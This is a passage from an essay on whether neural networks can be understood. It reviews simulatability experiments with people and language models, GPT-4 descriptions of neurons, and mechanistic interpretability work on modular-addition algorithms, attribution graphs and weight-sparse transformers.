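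The clearest dissent comes from Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of numbers. One famous neuron in an older image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata thinks it responds to a V shape that both share. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also find that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

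Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes several critics of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, so Hilton's figure is best read as a strong opinion. Cammarata accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing the algorithm the neurons carry out together.

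But the argument doesn't depend on who is right about this. Cammarata could have run the networks on the first day, but he spent many months studying neurons and circuits before reaching his conclusion. If he is right, people came to understand the networks by studying them, and the ability to run them was only a starting point.

Defenders of the "if" claim could reply that copying a network takes too little work to count as simulating it. When Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote programs to explain how people solve problems, they had to work out the steps themselves, which copying a file doesn't require. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes understanding depend on how someone got the program, even though the program is the same either way. A better reply draws on Chaitin's view that we understand something only to the extent that we can compress it, since a copy is exactly as long as the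 original. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) similarly requires a description of a circuit to be economical as well as faithful. Both replies add a condition to simulation, so anyone who makes them accepts that simulation alone is not enough.

Scientists who use networks can also simulate a process without understanding it. Someone who trained a network to predict the tides might understand them no better than the owner of the tide table does, and might not understand the network either. In Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the physicist Mario Krenn predicts that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this unacceptable because physics aims to understand everything from first principles, but he thinks that new tools, perhaps themselves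 AI systems, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

None of this refutes the simulation standard, but it makes the standard almost useless for judging whether people understand AI systems. Free choice may fail the standard, as Nozick feared, whereas a trained network meets it on both the existence and the possession readings as soon as training ends, because it already is a program. Large language models so far fail only the grasp reading, which requires people to know how the program works. A test meant to separate the networks people understand from those they don't must therefore require something that having a copy doesn't automatically provide.

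## Whether predicting an AI model's outputs shows that it is understood

One candidate for such a test is whether a person can do the simulation. Anyone can run a copy of a network, but someone who can predict its output must know something about it. Researchers use *simulatability* to mean how well someone can make such predictions, often with the help of an explanation. If simulatability measures understanding, we only need to change "we can simulate it" to "we can simulate it ourselves" to make the simulation standard useful for AI systems.

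### Working through a model by hand

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave a strict definition. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The three-line networks for exclusive-or easily meet this definition, but a large language model doesn't because it performs billions of calculations for every word.

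Lipton distinguished two limits on size, one on the whole model and one on the calculation for a single prediction. The two sizes can differ greatly in a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, branching at each answer. If every path through the tree has ten questions, the tree contains 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 questions. If every path has twenty, the tree contains over a million, but a prediction takes only twenty answers. A person could follow any one path through the larger tree without knowing what the rest of it does.

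Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable in itself, since a very deep tree can be less transparent than a small neural network. Researchers still often judge interpretability by a model's type and size. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 kinds of model on 216 datasets. They classed decision trees as simulatable and used a tree's size as a stand-in for how easily people can interpret it, because the results of tests with people would have been hard to compare at that scale.

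A clerk can step through the calculations in Newton's method without any insight into it. Lipton also wrote that someone should be able to contemplate the entire model at once, which is more demanding.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed tests that researchers could run. In *forward simulation*, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and must work out how to change the input to produce a different one. These tests check only for output match, whereas Lipton's definition requires mechanism match because the person follows the model's own steps. Doshi-Velez and Kim presented the tests as simplified substitutes for testing an explanation in real work, such as a doctor's diagnoses.

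### People who could see the whole model

Some models are small enough to show people in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear formula, which multiplies each feature of a flat by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some participants had a formula with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the amounts in the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose flats for which both formulas gave the same rounded price, so that only the presentation differed.

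In the first experiment, people practised on ten flats and then saw twelve new ones. For each new flat they guessed what the formula would predict, learned its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Someone who guessed $1.0 million when the formula predicted $1.2 million had a simulation error of $200,000. People who saw the two-feature formula had the smallest errors on average. Those who saw the eight-feature formula had the largest, even though they could see the complete mechanism and could have calculated every prediction by hand.

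The last two flats were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000, however small the flat was. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this exaggerated price than people who couldn't, even though they could see why it was so high. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

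Judging by the later experiments, the details of the formula probably distracted people from the flat. When people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, those with a visible formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. When a note pointed out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People may have understood the formula and still missed its mistake, because spotting it also required noticing that the flat was unusual. Someone can therefore be good at predicting a model without being good at telling when it is wrong.

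Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, looked at what makes a visible formula hard to predict. They received 334 responses to an online survey with two kinds of question. One kind asked for an output, such as the value of

(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The top is 41 and the bottom is almost exactly −1, so the answer is about −41. The other kind asked about general behaviour, for example whether the square root of sin(x − 3.14) always exists when x is between −1 and 1. It doesn't, because the sine is negative whenever x is positive. This second question resembles de Regt's test, since one can answer it without calculating any particular output.

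Virgolin and colleagues combined the share of correct answers with people's confidence in them, and fitted this equation to the results:

score = 79.1 − 0.2a − 0.5b − 3.4c − 4.5d

Here a is the number of symbols in the formula, b is the number of operations, c is the number of operations other than ordinary arithmetic (such as sines and powers), and d is the number of times one of these sits directly inside another. Putting a sine inside a power therefore lowers the score much more than adding a few terms, which suggests that size alone is a poor measure of simulatability. But the equation accounts for only about half of the variation. Virgolin and colleagues also merged the two kinds of question, so we can't tell from their score whether people who can calculate an output also see how a formula behaves in general.

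### Whether explanations help people predict

Most neural networks are too large to show people in full, so researchers give them explanations instead, such as a list of the words that most affected an output. The people in a test may predict some outputs correctly without any explanation. To find out what the explanations contribute, researchers calculate the gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

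Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured this gain for five kinds of explanation. They collected 2,166 responses in 39 tests with trained undergraduates. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal data to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 inputs with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again.

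The explanations never concerned the inputs in the test, so they couldn't give away the network's outputs. In some earlier experiments, an explanation might include the output that the student had to predict. Hase and Bansal also made sure that the network was wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who simply gave the correct answer every time would score 50%.

Without explanations, students predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% of those for incomes. Explanations clearly improved accuracy in only two comparisons. Those from a method called LIME, which approximates the network near one input with a simple weighted list, raised accuracy on incomes by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 20.1). Explanations that compared an input with a similar known example raised accuracy by 9.5 points (1.0 to 18.1) in a counterfactual test, in which students predicted the output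 for an altered input. Even these results need caution, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and we should expect about one to look significant by chance even if no explanation helped.

Two cases show how an explanation can help students predict the network's output or fail to. The network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version began "Mostly just bothers" but still mentioned the funny moment. LIME gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment" and negative weight to "sucks", so students could infer that the output would probably stay positive. Three of six answers were right before the explanations and five of six afterwards. In the other case, the explanation was a rule that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive output. The altered review no longer contained that word, so the rule gave students no information about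 the new output.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the network had reached its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. Explanations that combined several methods were rated among the best, but they raised accuracy on incomes by only 0.3 points. People's sense that they understand something is a poor guide to what they can do, as it was with zips and flush toilets.

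Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) adapted Feynman's line for the title of their paper, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online to predict how networks would classify pictures. Each person had three rounds of training on five pictures, and after each round predicted the network's output for seven new ones. During training, some people also saw heat maps marking the parts of a picture that most affected the network's output. Colin and colleagues removed the heat maps for the test because a map that encoded the answer would let people score perfectly without learning anything about the network.

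They tried six kinds of heat map on three tasks. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds for people without heat maps and for those with the kind that did best on each task:

| What the network distinguished | Without heat maps | With the best heat maps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% | 20.9 points |
| two families of leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% | 9.8 points |
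| kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 60.0% | 0.1 points |

Colin and colleagues report ratios instead of differences, so the husky result appears as 1.34. The first network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow, and a heat map makes that easy to see. No kind of heat map helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of an image the network uses, but not which feature of that part. A bright patch over the ears doesn't show whether their width or their pointedness matters. Across the three tasks, heat maps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike.

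They also found that the heat maps that helped people most were not the ones that scored best on common measures of *faithfulness*, which check whether the marked regions affect the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, usefulness and how understandable an explanation seems as three separate qualities. The gain measures only usefulness. A simplified or even false account of a network might also help people guess its outputs, so a large gain need not mean that an explanation is true.

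Later work further complicates the early results. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), Ross, Chen and colleagues pointed out that people can often finish a simulation test without looking at the explanation, for instance by guessing at multiple-choice questions. They made this harder with a task in which people move sliders that control a model until its output matches a target. The task distinguished models designed to be understandable from confusing ones much more reliably than a conventional test did. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports synthetic studies in which short explanations worked best for forward simulation under time pressure, whereas explanations that stay much the same for similar inputs worked best for counterfactual simulation. A simulatability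 score may therefore not carry over from one kind of question to another.

### Language models in place of people

Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one kind of explanation on one task costs about $50. That is modest for six kinds of heat map, but the largest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. Testing a description of each neuron at that price would cost about $15 million.

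In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI therefore used another language model, GPT-4, both to describe neurons and to predict their activity from the descriptions. (Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea, is the researcher who later argued that people can now understand most neurons.) The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes three steps. First, GPT-4 receives passages of text and the neuron's activity at each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. Second, GPT-4 receives only this description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activity at each word. Third, a program compares the predicted and real activity and calculates a score.

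The main score is a correlation. It is 1 if the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and around 0 if the prediction is no help. Suppose a neuron's real activity over five words is as follows, and GPT-4 makes predictions from two rival descriptions:

```
                       ate   an   apple   in   Paris
real activity           0    0      8     0      0
predicted: "fruit"      0    0     10     0      0
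predicted: "nouns"      0    0     10     0     10
```

The description "fruit" scores 1 and the description "nouns" scores 0.61. But "fruit" would still score 1 on this text if the neuron responded to the company Apple as well, or to any word that begins with "app". Finding the error would require testing the description on other texts.

Most descriptions scored poorly even by this measure. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary, which AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024) reproduces, that the "vast majority" scored poorly and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and used them to revise its descriptions.

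Later in 2023, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested the high-scoring descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They first checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts its description covered, and on no others. They then changed the neuron's activity to see whether the model's output changed as the description implied. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test, and in the second, changing the neurons' activity had little or none of the expected effect.

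The second result is more damaging. A neuron's activity might follow the mention of fruit perfectly even if the rest of the network does not use it, just as a few of the chip's transistors followed the brightness of a pixel they did not directly help set. Someone with a good description could then predict the neuron's activity without knowing what, if anything, it does in the model. Bills and colleagues had also experimented with scoring descriptions by switching neurons off, but the published score measures how closely the predicted activity matches the real activity.

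### Asking follow-up questions

Language models can also explain their own answers in ordinary sentences. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and others proposed a test of such explanations, called *counterfactual simulatability*. A reader uses the explanation to predict how the model would answer related questions, and the researchers then ask the model those questions. This differs slightly from Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual test, in which the reader looks for a change that would produce a given answer.

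For example, suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether a hamster can outlive a tortoise. Its explanation is that hamsters live for about three years and tortoises for over fifty. A reader should expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether a tortoise can outlive a hamster. If it answers "no" again, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model behaves.

The people who judged explanations in the study disagreed about questions such as "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought that an explanation of this type settled the question, because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't, because it didn't mention the lifespans of turtles or sharks. The researchers therefore told the judges to count only questions whose answers follow logically from the explanation. The *precision* of an explanation is the share of those questions on which the model gives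 the expected answer. If the explanation settles four questions and the model answers three as expected, the explanation's precision is 0.75.

High precision means that a model's explanations are consistent with its answers, not that the model reached those answers in the way it described. A model that had memorised which animals outlive which could score just as well as one that compared lifespans. Precision also counts predictions that the reader would have made without the explanation. Most people, for example, would expect a competent model to answer that tortoises outlive hamsters.

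Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth address this second problem in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). Their predictor sees a question about some background material, the model's answer and a new question about the same material, and predicts the model's answer to the new question. It then predicts again with the explanation added. Any improvement is a gain in the sense defined above. Their work supports the view that models' own written reasoning helps a predictor much more than lists of influential inputs do.

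The written reasoning may produce that gain by revealing how the model works, or by helping the predictor understand the background material and so find the correct answer to the new question. Either would raise the score if the model usually answers correctly.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined how far language models use explanations when they act as simulators. The simulators had to predict the outputs of small text classifiers, which, for instance, sorted biographies by profession or film reviews as positive or negative. A simulator could receive 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and an explanation of the classifier's behaviour, and then had to predict the outputs for 20 new texts. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

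In the most revealing test, they removed the examples and the explanations and told the simulator only what the task and the possible classes were. On several datasets it still predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs. A simulator that always gave the correct class would get only 50%, because it would match the classifier on every text that the classifier got right and on none of the others. Let b be the share of the classifier's errors that the simulator also makes. Even if it matches all the correct outputs, a score of 70% requires

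0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × b = 0.7

which gives b = 0.4. So the simulator made at least 40% of the same mistakes as a classifier it had no information about. Presumably the same ambiguous texts misled both. A biography of a dentist who performs operations might look like a surgeon's to either of them.

Adding examples and explanations changed few of the simulator's predictions. In one comparison, the classifier distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation sensibly linked the class "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed words such as "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against that class. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with either explanation. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate a classifier, even when its own answer would differ, generally lowered its scores.

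Explanations produced small gains with three of the four language models that Poché and colleagues tried, but the pattern reversed with the fourth. The gains were clearest when the classifier had to sort texts by similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge of the task helped less. Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators relied mostly on that knowledge, but note that their evidence doesn't prove that the explanations went unused.

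If the class names are hidden, the simulator has to choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1" and can't simply decide whether a text describes a surgeon. But an explanation can then score well just by giving away the names. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that linked each hidden class to its real name and contained nothing about how the classifier works, and it scored higher than every genuine explanation. Replacing the name with a synonym wouldn't solve the problem, because the simulator could still work out which class was which.

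All the simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also know more about each task and need the explanations even less. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more often on the classifier's errors, using unfamiliar tasks, and always including the empty explanation for comparison.

These shortcuts matter less for descriptions of neurons. Nothing in a language model's training indicates what neuron number 2,000 responds to, so the model can hardly predict the neuron's activity well without a description. The weaknesses in that case are the ones Huang and colleagues found.

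If a language model used every explanation perfectly to predict a network's outputs, this would show that the explanations contain information that can be used for prediction. A person who reads the same explanations may still be unable to predict the outputs, so the model's success would not mean that a person understands the network. If the language model is itself a large network, people may understand it no better than the network it predicts.

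### Prediction without understanding, and understanding without prediction

The experiments rest on an inference from prediction to understanding. Colin and colleagues write that we understand a model's rules if we can use them to predict its outputs. Their title makes the converse claim, that we understand a model only if we can predict its outputs, and both claims need qualification.

Anyone who knows their times tables can predict that a calculator will print 56 for 7 × 8, without knowing anything about its circuits. The more accurate an AI model is, the more of its outputs people can predict just by knowing the right answers. Lloyd's wife likewise knew what he would order without following his deliberations.

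A defender of simulation tests can reply that these people would fail if the questions were more varied. Chart would agree, since he judges understanding by the whole range of someone's simulations. The two networks from the previous section support this reply. Someone who knows only that both compute the exclusive-or can predict all four of their ordinary outputs. But the networks can differ on other inputs, and only someone who knows how each one works can predict when. So predictions are better evidence of understanding when the inputs are unusual or the model is wrong. Most of the tests above used a narrow range of inputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, used twelve flats in one neighbourhood.

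The "only if" claim has clearer counterexamples. We know exactly how Rule 30 works but have no shortcut to the millionth entry of its centre column. Someone might also discover that a network multiplies numbers by the method children learn at school, and still be unable to multiply two 50-digit numbers in their head. The people who had the eight-feature formula are a less certain case, because they could see how it worked, but their poor predictions may mean that they never really absorbed it.

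Chance also limits how well anyone can predict a model's outputs. If a language model picks one word with a probability of 0.6 and another with a probability of 0.4, someone who understands it perfectly will still guess wrong 40% of the time. A fair test would therefore score people on how well they predict the probabilities.

A weaker version of the claim in the title is more plausible. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict *some* things about it that they couldn't have predicted otherwise, such as which sorts of input will mislead it, even if they can't predict most individual outputs. De Regt asks for something similar from scientists. Someone who can't make even these predictions probably doesn't understand the model, however clear its explanations seem to them.

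Nearly all these tests change only the input, though, and many different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Changing part of the network distinguishes these mechanisms more directly. If we switch off h2 in the first exclusive-or network, it outputs 2 when both inputs are 1, and its other three answers stay the same. If we switch off h2 in the second, it outputs 0 when only y is 1, and nothing else changes. Someone who knows only that the networks compute exclusive-or can't work out which answer will go wrong in which network.

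## Whether a neural network can be rewritten as a program people can read

Someone who knows the three lines of each exclusive-or network can work out what switching off h2 will do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to make such predictions for larger networks. They try to identify the computations inside a trained network and write them down as a program that people can follow. On this view, we understand a network, or a part of one, when we can replace it with such a program. A copy of the network doesn't count, because nobody can follow its steps. The program must also match the network's outputs and respond as the network does when someone makes the same change to a part of both.

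### Curve detectors written by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt, using Google's image-recognition network InceptionV1. Some of the network's neurons respond to curves that face in a particular direction, and the paper traces how the network builds them from earlier neurons that respond to lines and edges. An arch, for example, has a rising line on its left, a level line at the top and a falling line on its right, so a neuron that adds up the evidence for these lines in these places will respond to arches.

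They then wrote a small program that filled in the weights of a new network (the numbers that training normally sets) without copying any from InceptionV1. The new network had hundreds of neurons in five layers. When they showed both networks drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the new network's curve neurons responded in roughly the same way as InceptionV1's. This comes close to meeting the standard Feynman wrote on his blackboard, since they had created the thing they claimed to understand. But the new neurons handled colours and textures badly, so the program captured only part of what InceptionV1's curve neurons do, and a test with drawn curves couldn't show what was missing.

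### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) went further in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* and worked out the algorithm a whole network uses. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

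For each pair of numbers a and b, the network gives a score to every possible answer c and picks the answer with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues found that the scores are very nearly a sum of five cosines of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

each multiplied by a constant. Here p is 113, and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. When c equals a + b modulo p, the angle in every cosine is a whole number of turns, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

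A smaller case shows how this works. Let p be 7, a be 5 and b be 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. With two cosines, for k = 1 and k = 2, the scores are:

```
answer c      0      1      2      3      4      5      6
k = 1      −0.22   0.62   1.00   0.62  −0.22  −0.90  −0.90
k = 2      −0.90  −0.22   1.00  −0.22  −0.90   0.62   0.62
total      −1.12   0.40   2.00   0.40  −1.12  −0.28  −0.28
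```

Either cosine alone would pick out the right answer, but the two together give it a much larger lead, because wrong answers that score high on one score low on the other. The lead matters more when p is 113, because with a single cosine the best wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right one 1. If all five cosines count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

The network computes these cosines in three steps. Write A, B and C for the angles 2πka/p, 2πkb/p and 2πkc/p. The network first looks up the sine and cosine of A and B, which amounts to placing each number on a circle. It then combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

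cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Finally, it compares the result with each possible answer:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

So the network adds numbers by adding angles. Nobody told it to do this, and few people would have guessed it.

Nanda and colleagues tested the algorithm by replacing parts of the network's computation with it. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a short formula in the sines and cosines for a single k. Replacing the activity of these neurons with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged and raised the network's loss by only 3%. (Loss is a measure of error that is 0 if a network is always right and completely certain.) They also replaced the final scores with the sum of five cosines, which accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores, and this reduced the loss.

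The researchers also found that removing any one of the five values of k from the scores made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry the sines and cosines of A + B, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

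These tests are much stronger evidence than a match between outputs, because they intervene on the intermediate steps. But the program doesn't match the network exactly, since it does the task slightly better. It leaves out some of the network's activity that adds only noise.

The program also helped to explain how the network learned. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon gave the right answers for these. It did badly on all the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rather suddenly learned to add them as well. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which cosines to look for, they could measure how well the network would do with those alone, and they found that it had been building the algorithm gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came later, while the network was losing the answers it had memorised.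 Nobody could have seen this from the network's answers, and having a copy of the network wouldn't have been enough to work out what to measure.

### Same sums, different algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks that add modulo p don't use this algorithm, which they call the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying sines and cosines together. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which controls how much each part of the input affects the others. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, the network still learned to add, but by another method, which they call the Pizza.

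The Pizza algorithm also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 12 and 4, and 11 and 5. The midpoints of all three pairs lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can read off the sum by finding the line nearest to the midpoint. The score for answer c is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

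The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and it is 0 when they are opposite each other, because the midpoint is then the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. With p = 12 and k = 1, the right answer gets these scores:

| Numbers | Sum | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
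| 11 and 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The network compensates for this weakness by using several circles with different values of k, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer on another. Zhong and colleagues examined a network that added modulo 59, in which one circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs and three circles gave it for 91.4%.

Researchers can tell which algorithm each network uses from its scores, but not from its answers alone. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores. The Clock formula, though wrong for this network, still accounted for about 75%. A program that fits a network fairly well may therefore still describe it wrongly.

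How different the two algorithms are depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm covers such variants. That can be true even though their steps differ, just as the table and gravity programs both predict tides. But predicting which sums a network will handle poorly requires the more detailed description, because only the Pizza algorithm does poorly on opposite numbers.

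A network can also look unreadable because people are describing it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo p seemed to use nearly every possible k at once, and researchers took this to mean that they had a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the method of analysis, which suited addition. The network turns multiplication into addition by using logarithms. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 run through every number except 0:

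```
power of 3     0   1   2   3   4   5
result mod 7   1   3   2   6   4   5
```

To multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7, we write each as a power of 3. The exponents are also 4 and 5, and they add up to 9. The powers of 3 repeat every six, so an exponent of 9 is equivalent to 3, and the third power of 3 is 6 modulo 7. This is correct, because 20 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 6. Once *The Discrete-Log Clock* analysed the network in terms of these exponents, only a few values of k mattered and the algorithm was readable. As with Rule 90's shortcut, the earlier failure to find a simple description was weak evidence that none existed.

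### Replacement models for language models

Nobody knows a language model's algorithm in advance, and its neurons are harder to interpret than those of a network that only adds. A common explanation, called *superposition*, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts.

In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to get around this by building *replacement models*. They trained a second network to replace a language model's neurons with millions of *features*, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyming word. For a given prompt, they could then draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features were active and how much each contributed to the others and to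 the output.

In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the two-step account, because a model that had only memorised an answer for Dallas would not be expected to name California's capital after the change.

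But their largest replacement model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. So to study a given prompt, they added a correction wherever the replacement differed from the original, and copied the original's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but the graph doesn't explain the corrections or why attention linked the words it did. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

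An attribution graph also describes what happens on one prompt, whereas a program should work for all of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that the connections between features are quite noisy if one tries to read them independently of any prompt. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examine one source of this noise. Suppose a network stores three features in just two numbers, as three directions 120 degrees apart:

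```
A = (1, 0)     B = (−0.5, 0.87)     C = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

If only A is active, the network stores (1, 0). A later part that detects B multiplies the stored numbers by B's and adds the results, which gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. Someone reading the weights would conclude that A suppresses B. But A might be a feature for French verbs and B one for football scores, which hardly ever occur together, so the apparent connection would be a side effect of storing both features in the same two numbers. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights, and anyone reading a network like a program has to know which connections to ignore. The same researchers had earlier found that many of the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of words.

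### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to keep networks from becoming tangled by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network has less room to spread a concept across many neurons.

To see whether this helped, they devised 20 simple tasks in which a network chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of parts, that could still do it when they froze all the other parts at their average activity. The circuits in the sparse networks were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. Removing only a circuit's parts severely harmed performance on its task.

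The circuit for closing a string of text is small enough to read in full. Python lets programmers put a string in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The network's method, which takes nine connections, is roughly this:

```
at the opening mark:       note that it is a quotation mark, and which kind
at the end of the string:  find the position with a quotation mark,
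                           copy its kind and print a mark of that kind
```

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list:

```
signal = 1 at each opening bracket, 0 elsewhere
depth  = average of the signal over the text so far
if depth is above a threshold, print two brackets, otherwise one
```

Anyone who reads this program can see a flaw in it, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten symbols give an average of 0.2, and the network correctly prints two. If the inner list continues until there are 40 symbols, the average is only 0.05 and the network will print one. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete network, and it did fail on long lists. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets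 in a comment before an ordinary list. Simulation tests should require predictions of this kind. Ordinary networks of similar ability also made the mistake with long lists.

A sparse network takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They studied only three circuits closely, and chose those because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several parts.

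Gao and colleagues have begun to test whether a network trained to be readable reveals anything about networks that weren't. They used *bridges*, which translate between the activity of a sparse network and that of an ordinary one trained beforehand. In the sparse network, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark. They then translated the change through the bridge, and the ordinary network became much more likely to print a single mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. Both experiments used networks with only four layers, so they show that the method can work but not how well it would work in larger networks.

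*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such networks can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary network. The zeros need no explanation. But a nonzero weight can contribute differently to several circuits, so explaining it on one task may not be enough.

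### Several programs for one network

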